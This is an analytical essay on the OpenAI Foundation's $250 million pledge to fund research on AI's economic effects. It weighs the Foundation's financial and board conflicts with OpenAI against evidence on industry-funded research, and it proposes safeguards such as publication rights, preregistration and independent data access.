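The Foundation has a structural conflict of interest, whatever anyone's motives. If it owns 26% of OpenAI, every $1 billion added to the company's value makes the Foundation $260 million richer, slightly more than the whole pledge. At a valuation of $852 billion, the announcement would have covered the pledge on paper if it had raised OpenAI's value by a little over 0.1%.

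The Foundation's grants could also lower the value of its stake in OpenAI. If it funded work on a well-designed tax on AI profits, Congress adopted the tax, and OpenAI's value fell by 5% as a result, the Foundation would lose about $11 billion, or 44 times its pledge.

That loss could still serve the Foundation's mission. If the tax money went to households that had lost their wages to AI, it might benefit humanity more than the Foundation's grants would have. A foundation run strictly for its mission would accept the loss in that case, but this one may not, since most of the people who would have to accept it also sit on the company's board.

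OpenAI could gain from research that either understates or overstates AI's effect on jobs. A study showing that firms stop hiring graduates once they adopt ChatGPT might encourage regulation and put off some customers. But investors pay more for software that can replace expensive employees, so a company about to sell shares might also like research that makes AI look more powerful than it is. A Foundation-funded forecast of imminent economic transformation therefore deserves as much suspicion as a Foundation-funded study that finds no harm to workers.

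### Shared directors and the attorneys general's conditions

The Foundation chooses the company's directors through its Class N shares, under terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These shares don't give the company's other shareholders a vote on who runs the Foundation or what it funds. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares even if it sold its 26% stake and invested the money elsewhere. Such a sale would remove most of the financial conflict, but the Foundation and the company would still share directors.

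When the recapitalization closed, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two such directors within a year, including the committee's chair, so the Foundation had to add only one more by October 28, 2026. On a board of eight, six people could still sit on both boards. Comparing the two boards' current members is the quickest way to see whether the Foundation did more than the minimum.

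Someone who sits on both boards must put the mission first as a Foundation director, but may usually weigh shareholders' interests too as a company director. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the original restructuring, counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware won from OpenAI. In its view, the most important is a rule that company directors may consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security.

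That rule probably wouldn't protect economic research. Suppose researchers asked OpenAI for records showing which jobs its business customers were automating, and managers worried that the results would come out during the share sale. Few lawyers would treat the request as a safety matter, so the company's directors could consider shareholders' interests when deciding whether to refuse it.

Other conditions give the states some warning if OpenAI tries to weaken the Foundation. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* explains that the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting its own governance rights. The nonprofit's board members must report to them twice a year on progress toward the mission, and senior people at the company must do so every quarter. The attorneys general can go to court over disputes. These powers could be quite important before a listing,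 when investors may press for ordinary corporate control. But none of these conditions determines which economists receive grants or what they may publish.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition think investors should worry about the arrangement too. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they urge the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. They write that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They also complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got a fair price in the recapitalization, and warn that a court or regulator could order the company to hand over more shares.

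Aguilar and Bracy's complaint about the price omits that an independent firm examined the transaction. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyze the deal, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Aguilar and Bracy may still be literally correct, because advising a regulator isn't quite the same as certifying a price.

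### Reactions to the pledge

Very few named people outside OpenAI seem to have commented on the pledge itself. No major union or prominent economist appears to have published a response. Most press reports summarized the announcement, and most criticism that might apply to the pledge is about the Foundation in general.

The best-known endorsement came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on X that AI "should dramatically increase quality of life and individual freedoms" and then listed the pledge's three areas. The American Bazaar reported this as Altman announcing his own initiative, although Siddarth and Zaremba had signed the announcement. This understandable mistake shows how hard it will be for the program to look independent if OpenAI's chief executive promotes it.

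The day before the pledge, Altman told a conference in Sydney that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* placed him among those who think predictions of a "jobs apocalypse" are overblown, but that phrase is the outlet's, and he was talking about what had happened so far. On the day of the pledge, Siddarth and Zaremba warned that the time left to prepare was "shorter than we're used to". The two positions are compatible, but the difference in emphasis is weak evidence that the Foundation wasn't just repeating the company's message.

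The blog SiliconSnark discussed the pledge and its timing under the heading "The Money Is Real. The Timing Is Louder," but gave no evidence about why the Foundation acted when it did.

Criticism of the Foundation in general is much easier to find, and much of it is older than the pledge:

- In October 2025, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not replied when asked for details of safeguards for the Foundation's independence.
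- Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.
- An advisory board that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit far more resources and consult communities about AI's effects, according to Fortune (2026).
- Philanthropy reporters have mostly covered how much the Foundation gives and how quickly it can hire.

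Vox asked more broadly whether the Foundation is a distraction. The question is fair because OpenAI's decisions about what to release, whom to sell it to and how much to charge will probably affect more workers than $250 million in grants. But the answer depends partly on what the grants pay for. A study showing which of those decisions were eliminating jobs would draw attention to the company's conduct, while a series of conferences on the future of work might distract from it.

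### The case against trusting the pledge

A skeptic can question the pledge's timing without believing that anyone at the Foundation is dishonest. OpenAI is trying to sell shares while politicians discuss making AI companies give the public a large part of their stock. The pledge helps present OpenAI as already dealing with the economic disruption caused by AI, and it equals 0.03% of the company's $852 billion valuation.

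Even a tiny political effect would be worth more to shareholders than that. A 50% tax payable in stock, like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, would take about $426 billion from OpenAI's existing owners. If the pledge made such a law 0.1 percentage points less likely, the pledge's expected value to those owners would be $426 million. Nobody has measured such an effect, but the example shows why a company might welcome the pledge even if the grants helped no workers.

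The skeptic's second argument is that few economists study transformative AI, so a funder with tens of millions of dollars could shape the whole field by choosing which questions to pay for. An economist with a $500,000 grant and two assistants whose salaries depend on its renewal may choose to study how workers can use AI well rather than whether OpenAI's prices are too high, even if nobody threatens her.

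OpenAI has already faced complaints about the independence of its own research. Wired reported in December 2025 that two members of its economic research team had left as the company became more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. The dispute involved the company, not the Foundation, but the Foundation's program may rely on the company's data and staff.

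### The case for taking the money

The Foundation's duty is to spend its money on its mission, whatever the company's plans. Delaying help for workers until after the listing to avoid looking opportunistic would have put the company's schedule ahead of that duty. The listing has since moved to 2027, so waiting could have delayed the help by a year or more.

Siddarth and Zaremba also named policies that could cost OpenAI a lot of money, including taxes on capital and windfall profits. This is decent evidence of good faith, because a pledge written only to reassure investors would probably have kept to training and AI literacy. The evidence is limited because OpenAI had suggested higher taxes on capital the month before, and such taxes would fall on every large company. A grant to design a tax aimed mainly at AI developers would be much stronger evidence.

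The final argument is that the research may not happen without the Foundation's money. On the day of the announcement, no other funder appears to have pledged as much specifically for AI's effects on work and incomes. Anthropic came close two weeks later with $200 million, and in October it went further, pledging 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). But Anthropic has the same kind of interest in the results. AI companies also helped launch the main new program for displaced workers (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*), though its policy lab takes no corporate money. Researchers who refused all funding connected to an AI developer would have to turn to governments and smaller funders such as Humanity AI.

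The defenders are right that the money is worth taking, but good intentions aren't enough to protect the research's independence, as the skeptics argue. Other industries have funded research into their own products for decades, and their record gives some idea of how large the problem could be.

### What happened when other industries paid for research

Medicine has the most evidence on how funding relates to research findings. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. At that rate, if half of independent studies reported favorable results, about 64% of company-funded ones would.

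The gap can be far larger where an industry's survival is at stake. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking, and in 2007, Lenard Lesser and colleagues examined studies of soft drinks, juice and milk. Economics has a similar example that doesn't involve a company. In 2021, Brian Fabo and colleagues compared central bankers' studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy, with studies by academics.

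| Research | Result compared | Authors or funders with a stake | No such stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking | Concluded that it wasn't harmful | 94% | 13% |
| Experiments on drinks and health | Reached a conclusion unfavorable to the drink | 0% | 37% |
| Studies of quantitative easing | Found a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | About 50% |

These comparisons don't prove that money changed anyone's findings. Drug companies may test mainly the treatments they expect to work, and tobacco companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger. Central bankers may know more about their own policies than academics do. But in each case, a reader who saw only the sponsored research would get the wrong impression, whether the sponsors changed researchers' minds or just chose whom to support.

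The central bank example is closest to the Foundation's Econ Lab, which would employ its own economists. Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects tended to have better careers afterward. An in-house economist at the Foundation could face the same incentive even without instructions from management.

Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of quality. Bias more often enters through the choice of question or decisions about what to publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues looked up 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished, and 11 appeared in a form that made the results look positive.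 As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

An industry can also pay for accurate research on a subject that suits it. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who emphasized exercise over diet as the answer to obesity. Exercise is good for people, so the studies could all have been sound. The equivalent for AI would be a large body of good research on training workers, with hardly any on whether AI companies charge too much or pay too little tax.

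Better rules can keep funders from controlling research. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets most of its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines. Outside scientists choose its projects, and it publishes the results whether or not they are welcome. In the late 1990s, industry critics attacked a Harvard study linking air pollution to early deaths, so the institute commissioned a reanalysis of the data. The reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the study's main findings, which supported tighter limits on pollution.

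### Safeguards to look for

Siddarth and Zaremba promise "independent" measurement, but the announcement sets no rules to protect that independence. Once the Foundation makes its first awards, the following would show whether the measurement is independent.

| Safeguard | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Published grant terms | The full agreement is online | Only the recipient's name and the amount are public |
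| Right to publish | The Foundation can comment within 30 days but can't block a paper | "Mutual agreement" on publication |
| Outside selection | A panel without financial ties to OpenAI ranks proposals | Staff can overrule the panel without explaining why |
| Recused directors | The Foundation names who stepped aside and from which decisions | A general conflict-of-interest policy with no record of its use |
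| Data access without a company veto | An outside body holds the data | OpenAI approves each question or paper |

The OpenAI Foundation already follows some of these principles in its People-First AI Fund, whose unrestricted grants don't tie recipients to OpenAI's products. That is a good precedent, but an economist studying OpenAI's effect on wages is much more of a threat to the company than a theater group choosing software.

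A right to publish also needs a public record of what researchers planned to do. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because the companies had registered them in advance. The Foundation could require each team to post its questions and methods before seeing results. If 20 teams registered studies of AI and layoffs and only 12 reported, anyone could ask about the other eight.

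Outside selection works best when the Foundation gives up control of a large sum at once. It could put $50 million into a separate institute with its own board and five years of guaranteed funding. The institute could publish several findings that hurt OpenAI without risking the next year's budget. Money from governments or from funders with no AI holdings would also help, as it did for the Health Effects Institute.

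Recusal is harder for the Foundation than for most charities because so many of its directors have a conflict of interest. If six of eight directors had to recuse themselves, the other two might be too few to make a valid decision. The board could instead delegate these grants to a committee of directors who don't serve at the company, joined by outsiders such as a labor economist and a union representative. The rules should also cover staff. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, so the Foundation should disclose whether he or anyone else who chooses grants owns shares in the company. Someone with $10 million of OpenAI stock would lose $200,000 if a study lowered the share price by 2%.

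A formally independent study can most easily go wrong in its data. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta gave outside academics access to Facebook and Instagram data. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over their papers. Even so, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in 2023. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics couldn't ask about records they didn't know existed. In 2021, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left about half of its US users out of data it had given to researchers for a separate project.

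An outside data center would avoid much of this. OpenAI could send usage records to a university or a national statistics office, with a full description of their contents. Economists would run their analysis there, and the center's staff would check the results only for information that could identify a person or a customer. OpenAI could point out mistakes but not stop publication. The Foundation may be able to insist on this arrangement, because under the California agreement its board decides what support from the company is reasonable. But most of the board's members are also directors of the company, so the members with no role at the company should make this decision too.

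The pattern of results would eventually provide another check. If 40 studies, independent of one another, each had a one-in-five chance of finding something awkward for OpenAI, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 7,500. With only five studies it would be about one in three, so a handful of early papers favorable to the company would prove very little.
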